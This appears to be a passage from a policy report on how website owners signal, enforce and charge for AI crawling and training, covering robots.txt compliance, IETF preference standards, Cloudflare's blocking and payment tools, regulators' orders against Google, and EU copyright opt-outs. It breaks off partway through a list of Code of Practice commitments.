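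Images raise a further problem because their owners express objections in so many places. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (November 2025), Lee, Hong and colleagues looked for signs of these objections in CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions. They estimated that at least 122 million items, about 1%, carried a copyright notice, and that between 9% and 13%, or over a billion images, had watermarks. Of the items from the 50 largest source websites, 60% came from sites whose terms prohibited scraping. A watermark claims ownership but does not necessarily refuse AI training, so these figures do not count opt-outs. But they show that the people who assembled the collection did not filter out material whose owners had tried to control its use.

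Compliance with robots.txt varies widely between crawlers. Liu and colleagues set up test websites and found that most large companies' crawlers respected the file. The clear exception was Bytespider, which belongs to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) used a university's web logs to follow 130 self-declared bots for 40 days while the researchers varied the robots.txt rules. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

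TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, reported that 13.26% of AI bot requests to its customers' sites ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and its customers' sites are not typical of the web. Crawlers can give false names, so studies based on declared names may attribute an impostor's visits to the company it names and will miss crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers.

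These results suggest that robots.txt works fairly well against the named training crawlers of large developers, but poorly against search tools, small scrapers and anyone who hides their identity. It is still useful, because large developers build the models that reach the most people. However, it does little to help a website owner identify a developer that is trying to avoid detection.

### Separate preferences for training, AI use and search

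The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group on 7 January 2025 to let owners say what others may do with their content after fetching it. Under its charter, published on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, the group is to define a vocabulary of preferences, ways of attaching them to content and a method for reconciling conflicting preferences. The charter excludes technical enforcement, methods for authenticating crawlers, registries of preferences and audits of AI training. The standard, once finished, would therefore give publishers no way to check whether developers had followed their preferences.

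The latest vocabulary, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has three categories.

| Category | Label | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Training | train-ai | Using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model | Training models only to classify, rank or score |
| AI Use | ai-use | Giving a generative model content as input, if the user did not provide it directly | Anything that counts as training |
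| Search | search | Selecting content and sending users to its original location | Summaries |

Suppose a newspaper publishes an article about a flood. Training a chatbot on the article falls under AI Training. Having a chatbot look up the article to answer a question about the flood falls under AI Use. Showing the headline, a link and a short excerpt on a results page falls under Search.

The search category overrides the other two. If the newspaper allows search but refuses AI training, a search engine may still train models on the article, as long as it uses those models and their output only to run a search service that meets the conditions. A company that uses one model for both search and a chatbot could not rely on this exception.

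For each category, a preference can be allowed, disallowed or, if the owner has not expressed one, unknown. The draft does not recommend a default for unknown preferences. This is a large gap, because developers could follow the specification whether they treat an unknown preference as permission or refusal. When two statements conflict, the stricter one applies.

The group has not decided whether to keep a passage that would extend the preferences beyond the original developer. Under this passage, a developer that followed a site's training preferences and then distributed its model would also have to pass on the preferences attached to the training material, or at least explain which uses of the model were consistent with them. This could help a company further down the supply chain learn which restrictions it had inherited.

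### Attaching a preference to a page

Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, propose two ways of attaching a preference. The first adds a new kind of line to robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
```

A crawler would first use the Disallow line to determine which pages it may fetch, then the Content-Usage lines to determine how its operator may use them. In this example, the owner refuses AI training on everything except the press pages. The drafts carry no usage preference because crawlers should not fetch them.

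The second way is an HTTP header, a line of information that a server sends with a page or image but that browsers do not normally display. The server would add "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to its response. A site with many contributors could let each of them choose a preference and send it in the header with their work.

Neither robots.txt nor an HTTP header controls copies that already exist. A crawler applies the version of robots.txt that is current when it fetches a page, so a later change has no effect until the crawler fetches both the new file and the page again. If someone copies an image to another website, the original site's header and robots.txt don't apply to the copy. Owners could embed a preference in the image file so that every copy included it, but each file format would need its own method, and plain text has no standard place for such a preference.

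Keller and Thomson note that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server. A developer cannot tell whether it expresses the wishes of the author, the publisher or the hosting company.

### Why the standards process has been slow

The IETF makes rules in an unusually open way. Its *Contributing to AI Preferences* explains that the group has no membership and that anyone who takes part belongs to it. Decisions depend on rough consensus, which the chairs judge by whether the group has dealt with the serious objections, not by counting votes. Decisions made at a meeting may still be provisional, and those in the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) are listed as subject to confirmation on the mailing list.

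In practice, people whose employers pay for their time can take part much more easily than freelance illustrators can. Google and Mozilla employees wrote the attachment draft, and the vocabulary's editors come from Mozilla and Open Future, a European organisation that campaigns for a digital commons. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that participants from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have been active, while OpenAI has contributed very little.

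The group originally planned to finish both documents by August 2025, but it was soon arguing over how broad the categories should be. According to the minutes of the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025), Suresh Krishnan, one of the two chairs, defended a general category because it would let owners refuse everything and then permit only the uses they understood. Paul Keller connected the general category to European copyright law, which lets owners opt their works out of text and data mining, a broader activity than training generative models. By July, much of the argument was about AI use, according to Open Future (2026).

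The working group then failed to pass a last call, the final check before a document is sent on for approval. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated account of the November meeting, describes the group as "back to square one". By then, the deadline had moved to August 2026.

Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) describes an October 2025 discussion in which most participants assumed content owners wanted to appear in search results, while many owners wanted to refuse other uses by finished AI systems. Participants from AI developers that also run search engines wanted to define search by what the user sees rather than by how the system works, because search engines have used AI internally for years.

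A representative of one search engine then confirmed that modern search needs AI training on the pages in its index to produce good results. A search engine therefore could not meet the request of a website owner who allowed search but refused all training. The drafters responded by including the necessary training in the search category, which they temporarily called "Lederhosen" because they could not agree on a name. The current text still allows for this training within the search category.

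Agreeing on a word did not settle the commercial question of competition with the original work. According to the November 2025 IETF minutes, one participant argued that people care whether the result competes with the original, not which technology produced it. But a signal based on competition would require a crawler's operator to predict the market effect of every use, which is much harder to automate than checking whether a page contains a link.

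The group made progress in 2026 partly by trying to define less. In the March minutes (IETF, 2026), Mark Nottingham, the other chair, explained that the group had taken many contentious terms out of the vocabulary and tended to make progress at special meetings but little between them. After another meeting in late August, participants had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search and made progress on AI training, according to Cooper, but they were still arguing over AI use. The September draft includes a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus, and the attachment draft was still with the working group in late November, three months past its second deadline.

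Developers can keep collecting data while the group argues, so the delay harms publishers more than it harms AI companies. A majority vote might not have helped, because nobody has to adopt an IETF standard and the main crawler operators would probably have ignored a signal they had voted against.

### The signal that four companies announced in October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour a new shared signal. On the same day, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted the specification to the IETF and told the working group that Anthropic had begun implementing it. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, uses the existing grammar of robots.txt. The owner writes an ordinary group but puts the name of a purpose where the name of a crawler would go:

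```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses permission for AI training on the whole site except the press kit, but it does not stop any crawler from fetching the pages. Google used the same method for Google-Extended, but here one name covers every participating company.

The design has a practical advantage over the working group's new Content-Usage line. Google's software discards robots.txt lines it does not recognise, but it can already read a group with an unfamiliar name (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). Site owners have to add the group themselves. A site that uses an asterisk group to block every unnamed crawler has still not expressed a preference under the new system.

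The companies' commitments differ in timing and scope, as Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, sets out.

| Company | When it will honour the signal | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027, as it crawls | Stops treating the older NoArchive and NoCache tags as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027 |
| Google | Early 2027 | Also keeps the site out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages |
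| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Keeps its existing crawler controls |
| Anthropic | No date | Had started work on it by 30 October |

Microsoft's change could surprise site owners, because a site that relies on the older tags will lose its opt-out in March unless someone adds the new group or uses one of Microsoft's other new controls. Google's broader interpretation could also surprise owners who want to refuse training but still have Gemini cite their sites. Neither company will lower a site's ordinary search ranking because of the signal.

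OpenAI's promise is worded more narrowly. *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* refers to "foundational generative AI training", calls the effort voluntary and leaves implementation details for a later update. It is not yet clear whether OpenAI would count fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, as foundational training, although the working group's definition covers any change to a generative model's parameters.

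The signal makes it easier to refuse, because one short group can replace separate entries for each of the four companies. It does not affect developers that have not signed up or datasets that already exist. An owner who wants to keep out Bytespider or Common Crawl still has to name them.

### Alissa Cooper's reading of the announcements

Cooper, who runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, and used to chair the IETF, thinks much of the coverage overlooked how the announcements relate to the standards process. Kelley's document is an individual draft, which anyone can submit and which has no formal standing. People submit more than a thousand of these a year. The working group has adopted the vocabulary and attachment drafts by rough consensus, but it had not considered Kelley's when the companies announced their support.

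Cooper argues that this may not matter. If the largest AI and search companies read the signal and site owners add it to their files, it could become the usual way to refuse training, regardless of what the IETF eventually approves. Cooper writes that all four have committed to support it by 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic have made less firm promises than that.

A weakness of this arrangement as governance is that four companies chose which preference to honour first. They used the working group's definition of AI training but passed over search, although the group had provisionally agreed most of a definition for that too. Publishers now have less leverage over the remaining categories, because the companies can point to an opt-out that already exists.

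Cooper's main criticism is that the signal has no equivalent for search. Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market and could have made it simple for a site owner to allow search while refusing AI training. The signal also doesn't cover AI use in general, just as the industry's attention has shifted from training to how finished models use web pages.

The companies offer some of these choices separately. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, reports that Bing will let owners refuse training, grounding (giving a model web pages on which to base its answer) or both, and still appear in its search results. Google began to introduce an opt-out from its AI search features in June. Southern (2026), in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*, notes that owners could not yet see how many clicks those features brought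 them, which makes it hard to decide whether to opt out. Each of these controls applies to only one company, so owners again have to manage separate instructions on AI use.

### Open access and the publishers' case

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objects to the whole direction of the IETF's work. Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that being able to read public information with automated tools is a central benefit of an open internet. Journalists, researchers and watchdog groups use crawlers for work such as reporting news and finding security flaws, and few of them could negotiate with every website they need to examine. A company under investigation could use a signal meant for AI developers to discourage scrutiny.

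The changes to the vocabulary both strengthen and weaken this objection. The December 2025 version (Keller and Thomson, 2025) listed reasons that might justify ignoring a preference, including free expression, research, preservation and accessibility. For example, an archive might ignore a preference to give better access to historical pages, or a disabled person might do so to generate captions. The September 2026 version drops the list and leaves the question outside the specification. People who rely on those exceptions have lost some support, since a cautious university or library may obey a signal even when it has good reason not to.

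However, the categories have become narrower. The current version has no general category for automated processing, so if a journalist downloaded ten thousand council documents and searched them for a name, this would not fall under AI Training or AI Use. If the journalist used a language model to read them, one of those categories might apply, depending on whether the documents count as material that the user provides directly. The group is still debating whether linking to a document counts as providing it.

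Open access to their sites no longer reliably brings publishers readers, because an AI summary can answer a question using a newspaper's reporting without sending anyone to the newspaper. Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when a summary appeared and in 15% when it did not. The summaries may not have caused the whole gap, since the searches in the two groups may have differed, but publishers have good reason to worry about it.

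The publishers' case is therefore strongest for AI use, which the shared signal mostly leaves out. EFF's objection is also strongest there, because a broad refusal of AI use could also restrict researchers and people who use AI to make pages accessible. A narrower category for answers that replace a visit to the page would serve publishers better and do less harm to others. Participants suggested such categories before the Zürich meeting, but the drafters there left them for later.

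## Blocking, identifying and charging AI crawlers

A robots.txt rule can't stop a crawler whose operator ignores it. To block one, a website needs a system that inspects each request and can refuse it. Many sites get this from a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers stand between a website and its visitors. More than 20% of the web sits behind one CDN, Cloudflare, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Cloudflare employees Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. Millions of site owners who could do little separately can therefore act through one firm. This makes a CDN the closest equivalent on the data side to a cloud company that can refuse a customer.

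### How a network recognises a crawler

A site that joins a content delivery network (CDN) changes its entry in the internet's address system so that visitors reach the CDN's servers first. Those servers store copies of the site's pages in many cities so that they load faster, and absorb attacks that would overwhelm the site's own server. Because every request passes through its servers, the CDN can also choose to deliver the page, demand proof that the visitor is human, or return an error, which leaves a crawler with nothing to copy.

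The simplest way to identify a crawler is by the name it sends with each request, but anyone can fake that name. The CDN therefore compares it with the network address the request came from, since companies such as Google and OpenAI publish the addresses their crawlers use. This exposes a scraper that falsely calls itself GPTBot. To catch scrapers that pose as ordinary browsers, CDNs also look at behaviour, such as how fast a visitor moves through a site and whether its connection matches the browser it claims to be. CDNs can only make informed guesses from these signals, and they sometimes block real people.

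In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of hiding its crawler. Cloudflare had set up new websites that barred all bots, asked Perplexity about them and received detailed answers. It concluded that Perplexity switched to undeclared names and changing addresses when a site refused its declared crawler. Perplexity disputed this, saying that Cloudflare had misattributed some of the traffic and that Perplexity's software fetched pages because users had asked about them. Whichever company was right, a system based on declared names depends on crawlers being honest, as Chowdhury (2026) notes in *terms.txt*.

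Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, replaces the declared name with a cryptographic signature. The crawler's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. The crawler signs each request with the secret key, and the receiving site or its CDN checks the signature against the published key. Each signature covers the receiving site's address and soon expires, so an impostor gains little by copying it. In Chowdhury's tests, the check took about 0.12 milliseconds. An IETF working group adopted the proposal on 1 September 2026.

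A signature proves who sent a request but not what the sender will do with the page. People who want to scrape anonymously can leave their requests unsigned. Signing becomes hard to avoid only if sites block unsigned bots, and that would block a student's unsigned home-made crawler as well as a company trying to hide its identity.

### Cloudflare's default block

On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare began to block AI training crawlers by default on every new website that joined its network, unless the owner chose otherwise. The default mattered more than the option to block because few people change settings. Few Squarespace users, for example, turned on its setting to block AI crawlers. Briefly's *Cloudflare Has Blocked 416 Billion AI Bot Requests Since July 1* summarizes a WIRED interview with Cloudflare's chief executive. That total may include many requests from the same crawler for the same page.

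A year later Cloudflare replaced the single switch with three. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, define the categories as follows:

- **Search** crawlers build an index that later answers questions about a site.
- **Agents** visit a page in real time to do something for a person.
- **Training** crawlers collect material to train or fine-tune a model.

An owner can block each category everywhere, only on pages with advertisements, or nowhere. For websites that have joined Cloudflare since 15 September 2026, the default allows search crawlers and blocks training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements. Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. Free customers who had not changed their settings were due to move to the new defaults on 15 September, according to Search Engine Journal.

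Cloudflare also keeps a register of "Verified" bots, whose operators must identify themselves honestly and not abuse their access. The company blocks other bots by default. A bot that ignores a site's limits on reusing its content can lose its Verified status, and with it access to much of the web. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) explains that since October the company has continuously checked whether Verified bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a server tells them they are sending too many requests. This gives robots.txt an enforcement mechanism that the standard lacks, but only on Cloudflare's network.

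### One paid request, from refusal to delivery

Owners can also charge. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, which opened as a private trial in July 2025, uses the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s and hardly anyone had used. Suppose that a newspaper charges $0.002 a page and a developer's crawler wants one article:

1. The crawler requests the article and signs the request.
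2. Cloudflare checks the signature, finds that the newspaper charges this crawler and withholds the article. It returns code 402 with the line "crawler-price: USD 0.002".
3. The crawler's software compares the price with its operator's limit and repeats the request, adding "crawler-exact-price: USD 0.002".
4. Cloudflare delivers the article with a line confirming the charge.
5. Cloudflare later bills the developer and pays the newspaper.

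The price is Chowdhury's illustration and not a market rate, but it shows who could afford such a system. Common Crawl adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month:

3 billion × $0.002 = $6 million

5 billion × $0.002 = $10 million

A developer that uses a $35 billion data centre would hardly notice this bill, but a nonprofit archive or a university could not pay it. If the newspaper had a million articles, each developer that copied them all once would owe it only $2,000.

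The small sum points to a flaw in charging by the crawl. A developer can crawl an item once and use it a thousand times, as TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026) notes. In July 2026 Cloudflare began testing Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when their content appears in an answer, with two small AI search companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com. These payments are closer to the value of the content, but a CDN probably has to rely on the AI company's records to count answers, whereas it can count page requests itself.

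### Licence terms that software can read

A licence can set terms other than price. Really Simple Licensing, a format that a group of publishers and technology companies released in final form in December 2025, lets a site's robots.txt point to a file of licence terms. The terms can offer the content for free, in return for credit, by subscription, or for a payment per crawl or per answer. Cloudflare has added a signal with three levels, which allow a bot to use a page without storing it, index it with an excerpt and a link, or summarise and reproduce it in full.

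Neither kind of statement stops a crawler by itself. Chowdhury's proposal links the terms to a check on the website's own server, so that a site can enforce them without a CDN. A shortened version of such a file might read:

```
Path: /articles/
Purpose: search     allow
Purpose: archive    allow
Purpose: train-ai   charge 0.002 USD/request
```

The crawler declares its purpose and signs the declaration. The server then refuses the request, charges for it or delivers the page, and issues a signed receipt for each page it delivers. In a laboratory test on one processor, the signed exchanges added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds to a request. Chowdhury has not tested the system on real traffic, and acknowledges that a developer can still declare "search" and then train on the page. The site would, however, hold signed evidence of what the developer promised.

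### Prices and adoption in 2026

Pay Per Crawl was still a trial in September 2026, and Cloudflare does not appear to have published typical prices or total payments. The company has opened a waiting list for a broader service. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) describes it as a way to charge for any web page, dataset or programming interface behind Cloudflare's network. Buyers would pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency.

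Most of the money publishers are known to receive from AI companies comes from negotiated licences. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They argue that blocking helped publishers negotiate, partly because publishers can see from the records of blocked requests which companies want which pages. This is plausible, but Cloudflare sells the blocking tools, and many of the agreements predate its default block. Weiss and colleagues concede that such deals are unlikely to replace all the revenue publishers have lost.

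### Crawlers that serve both search and AI

Blocking works best when each crawler has one purpose. A site owner can refuse OpenAI's training crawler and still admit its search crawler. But Googlebot is a mixed-use crawler that collects pages for both Google's ordinary search results and its AI features. Of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify in June 2026, 52% were for training and over 36% came from mixed-use crawlers.

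Blocking Googlebot is rarely practical for a site, because Google supplies about 88% of referral traffic by Cloudflare's estimate. Cloudflare also compares the number of pages each company's crawlers fetch with the number of visitors the company sends back. In mid-2026, according to Chowdhury, Google fetched about five pages per visitor, Perplexity nearly 190, OpenAI several hundred and Anthropic just under 2,000, down from 38,000 a year earlier. These ratios may exaggerate the gap, because visits from apps often do not show where the visitor came from. The gap still explains why a publisher will block other AI companies' crawlers but allow Google's.

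Google replies that owners can already refuse training through Google-Extended, a robots.txt entry that does not affect a site's place in search. But Google-Extended does not cover AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) or the chatbot-like AI Mode. *Нова політика Cloudflare змушує компанії зі штучним інтелектом платити видавцям за контент* (Сизов, 2026) notes that Googlebot also collects pages for both.

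In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that from 15 September it would treat crawlers with several purposes according to whichever purpose a site restricted most. A site that blocked training would then have blocked Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's BingBot too, and might have dropped out of search results. Cloudflare hoped this would push the companies to use separate crawlers for separate purposes.

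Cloudflare did not carry out the threat in that form. On the day of the deadline, its *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation and a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reports that the new setting lets mixed-use crawlers still fetch pages for search when a site refuses training. Google and Apple already honoured training opt-outs, while Bing's support for one in robots.txt was still pending.

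The retreat shows the limit of what a network can enforce. A CDN can block a request, but it cannot control how a page is used after delivery. Once Googlebot has the copy, the owner again depends on Google's promise, and only someone with access to Google's systems can check whether Google keeps that promise.

### What competition authorities have required of Google

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest, using a law that lets it write rules for individual technology companies.

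| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | The CMA designates Google as having strategic market status in general search |
| 3 June 2026 | It orders Google to let publishers withhold search content from generative AI |
| 17 June 2026 | It orders Google to rank results fairly, including in AI search features |
| 3 December 2026 | Most of the publisher order is due to take effect |
| 3 March 2027 | Controls for individual pages are due |

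The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* covers both training models on web pages and grounding answers in them. It applies to Google's AI search features and to separate products such as Gemini. Google may not punish a site for opting out, for example by ranking it lower, and must give publishers clear figures on how users engage with their content in AI search. Google also may not get around an opt-out by acquiring the same content elsewhere, which a crawler block cannot prevent.

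The order does not make Google split its crawler, and it protects publishers only in results shown to people in the UK. But Google has to file regular compliance reports, so the regulator can ask what happens after the crawl.

Google began testing an opt-out in its Search Console, the tool site owners use to manage their listings, on the day of the order. A site that opts out gets no visits from the AI features, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026). Opting out is much more useful to publishers if they do it together. If only one newspaper withdraws, Google can write its summary from a competitor's report, and the newspaper's readers may still look only at the summary.

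The European Commission opened its own investigation into Google in December 2025. It has asked publishers to say by 28 August 2026 whether they will use Google's opt-out and why, and their answers could decide the outcome (The Express Tribune, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). Five French publisher groups have since added evidence from the French launch of AI Overviews on 22 July. Google could be fined up to 10% of its global annual revenue (Rijo, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, 2026).

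### Whether withholding web content still constrains developers

Blocking comes too late for pages that developers have already copied. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without pages from sites that had refused AI crawlers by January 2025. Leaving out those pages reduced general knowledge very little, but removing major publishers hurt performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. This suggests that owners of scarce expert material have more bargaining power than owners of ordinary pages, though the result is only a rough guide because the models were tiny by current standards and more sites now refuse crawlers.

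Sites have more power over answers about recent events. A chatbot cannot find yesterday's court ruling in an old archive, so its operator needs continuing access to news sites. A publisher can cut off that access at any time by blocking search crawlers and agents, much as a cloud company can cut off inference. The publisher then loses any readers those services would have sent.

Developers have several substitutes for freely crawled pages. They can license archives, which keeps the publisher in control but costs money that small developers may not have. Google and Meta can draw on material that users upload to their own services, so they would probably gain an advantage over newcomers if websites generally blocked crawlers. Developers can also use synthetic data. Some of it is rephrased web text, which still requires an original. Programs can also generate mathematics and coding problems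 and check the answers without copying anyone's page, but they cannot supply facts about what happened in a war or a clinical trial.

Another substitute is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

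Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an American official who says Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

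How its content reaches a model matters more to a publisher than the exact share. A newspaper can block a Chinese developer's crawler, but the developer may still train its model on the answers of an American model that learned from the newspaper's articles. The newspaper cannot see this happen, but the American developer can see the accounts and prompts, so it becomes the control point. Like cloud companies, it has difficulty finding out who is behind an account.

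### The charge that Cloudflare has become a gatekeeper

Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, object that Cloudflare's settings now act as policy for much of the web. The company decides which bots go on its block list, without public oversight, and also wants to broker payments for crawling. It might be tempted to block a crawler that competes with a business partner. Hogg and Hwang expect large AI companies to buy the access they need, while researchers, archives and start-ups lose theirs. Small websites might disappear from future datasets because nobody will negotiate with them. Hogg and Hwang would prefer an open standard that any site could use and any crawler could follow.

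The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, also worries about one company being both enforcer and marketplace operator, but is less sure about the effect on competition. Posted prices could help a start-up that has no lawyers to negotiate with publishers, and large developers could no longer scrape for free. Whether the market helps start-ups will depend on the prices. At $0.002 a page, a start-up could buy a specialised collection but not a copy of the web.

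Cloudflare replies that site owners can change every default, that search crawlers are still welcome, and that bots that are open about their purpose get more access. Lee and Becker argue that before these tools, a small site had to let AI companies train on its pages or risk being invisible in search. Publishers make a similar case. In Cloudflare's announcement of the 2025 block, Roger Lynch, chief executive of Condé Nast, called it "a critical step toward creating a fair value exchange". In the same announcement, which ITPro's *Cloudflare says AI companies have been scraping content without limits* quotes, Steve Huffman of Reddit said that everyone who crawls, including researchers, should have to say who they are.

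Chowdhury answers the charge of enclosure differently, arguing that sites were already closing, and doing it crudely, because robots.txt cannot distinguish an archive from a commercial training pipeline. Better categories would let owners admit the archive. This is a good but limited reply to Hogg and Hwang, and Cloudflare's categories do not yet support it. Lee and Becker list eleven types of behaviour, including price scraping, podcast feeds and checks on advertisements, but no separate type for archiving or academic research. Adding one, open by default to crawlers that identify themselves, would burden publishers little and remove much of the harm to bystanders.

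The concern about unchecked power is harder to answer. Lee and Becker present the loss of trusted status across a fifth of the web as a deterrent, and it could ruin a small crawler operator. With that much power over access, Cloudflare should give operators written reasons and an independent appeal, as a cloud company should before it suspends a developer. Chowdhury's system would reduce the need for this by letting sites enforce their own terms, but each site would then have to maintain the software and decide which crawlers to trust, and many owners use Cloudflare to avoid that work.

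## Legal duties on training data: opt-outs and disclosure

A publisher that cannot keep a crawler out may still have a legal claim against the company that runs it. EU copyright law gives legal force to certain machine-readable opt-outs, and the AI Act requires developers to look for them and to publish a summary of their training data. California requires disclosure but doesn't give publishers an opt-out, and Japan generally requires neither. Courts have so far been fairly lenient about training itself, but much stricter with developers that took books from pirate libraries or whose models reproduce the original works.

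### The European route, step by step

Training a model requires copying works, which normally requires the owner's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive allows anyone to copy works for text and data mining, which the Directive defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and trends (quoted in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar 2026). An Advocate General is an independent adviser to the judges of the EU Court of Justice.

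A developer that wants to rely on this permission and sell its model in Europe has to do five things:

1. It must have lawful access to the works it copies.
2. It must check whether the owner has reserved the right to mine them. For material on the public web, the reservation should be machine-readable. If there is a valid one, the developer needs a licence or has to leave the work out.
3. It may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires.
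4. Under the AI Act, it must have a copyright policy for finding and respecting these reservations.
5. It must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Article 3 of the Directive separately permits research organisations, libraries and museums to mine works for scientific research. Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2* points out that owners cannot opt out of this. A nonprofit can therefore build a dataset from works whose owners have refused permission, and companies may later find that dataset useful.

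### What counts as machine-readable

In the leading case on opt-outs, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit, to stop it from copying one of his photographs. LAION built a free dataset of 5.85 billion image links with descriptions, which developers have used to train image generators. In 2021 it downloaded the photograph from a stock-photo agency's website to check that the description matched the image. The dataset contains the link and the description but not the picture. The agency's terms of use banned automated programs.

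A regional court in Hamburg dismissed the claim in September 2024 under the research permission. The city's higher court dismissed the appeal in December 2025, holding that both permissions covered the download (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). The agency could reserve rights on the photographer's behalf, but its reservation was not machine-readable. Commercial use of the dataset did not affect the research permission, because no company had a decisive influence over LAION.

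According to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), the higher court asked whether software could interpret a refusal well enough to leave the work out automatically. It judged this by the technology of late 2021, before language models that could read ordinary terms of use were widely available. Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same result for a download made in 2025. As ECIJA's *Germany* notes, anyone who claims to have opted out must also prove that software could have read the refusal at the time, which may be difficult years later.

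The case has since moved to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. At a hearing on 3 September 2026, the presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy, but said the court might have to refer questions to the EU Court of Justice before deciding whether the download was lawful (Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*). Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the decision. Even a final ruling may leave many questions unresolved, because LAION was checking a description rather than training a generative model.

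Other European courts have disagreed about what form an opt-out must take. In 2024 an Amsterdam court required an opt-out that automated systems can detect and process in practice. The publishers in that case had disallowed only certain named AI crawlers in robots.txt, and the defendant's crawler was not among them. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a ban on scraping that appeared on an ordinary web page of policies.

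KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that Szpunar's opinion treats robots.txt as a suitable way to opt out and specifically accepts Google-Extended. Terms of use might also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. If the Court agrees, developers will have many more opt-outs to check for, because many sites object to crawling only in their terms. Companies that sell language models can hardly argue that their software cannot process terms written in English. LAION argued that a crawler must also classify the restriction correctly, and terms of use are often ambiguous about data mining.

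### Whether ignoring robots.txt is unlawful

In the EU, a crawler's operator breaks copyright law by copying without permission, not merely by ignoring robots.txt. A valid reservation removes the permission that Article 4 would otherwise give, but the operator may still have a licence or be able to rely on the research permission.

Ziff Davis, which publishes sites such as CNET, claimed that OpenAI had broken the US ban on circumventing technical protections by ignoring the robots.txt files on Ziff Davis's sites. Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed this claim in December 2025. He compared the files to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does nothing to block entry. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had infringed copyright by copying the pages.

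Szpunar considers access unlawful if a chatbot gets around an effective technical measure such as a paywall. A content delivery network's blocks may therefore help a publisher in court even when a scraper has evaded them.

### The copyright policy and the Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties on training data apply to every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, however much computation it used, including developers that publish their models' parameters under an open licence. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the Act's preamble, developers must have the copyright policy no matter where the training took place. Lawyers dispute how far this requirement can reach, since copyright law is national and a preamble does not bind courts.

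A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, shows developers one way to meet the duties. Its signatories promise to:

- obey robots.txt, and other machine-readable opt-outs that are widely used
- crawl without circumventing paywalls or similar barriers
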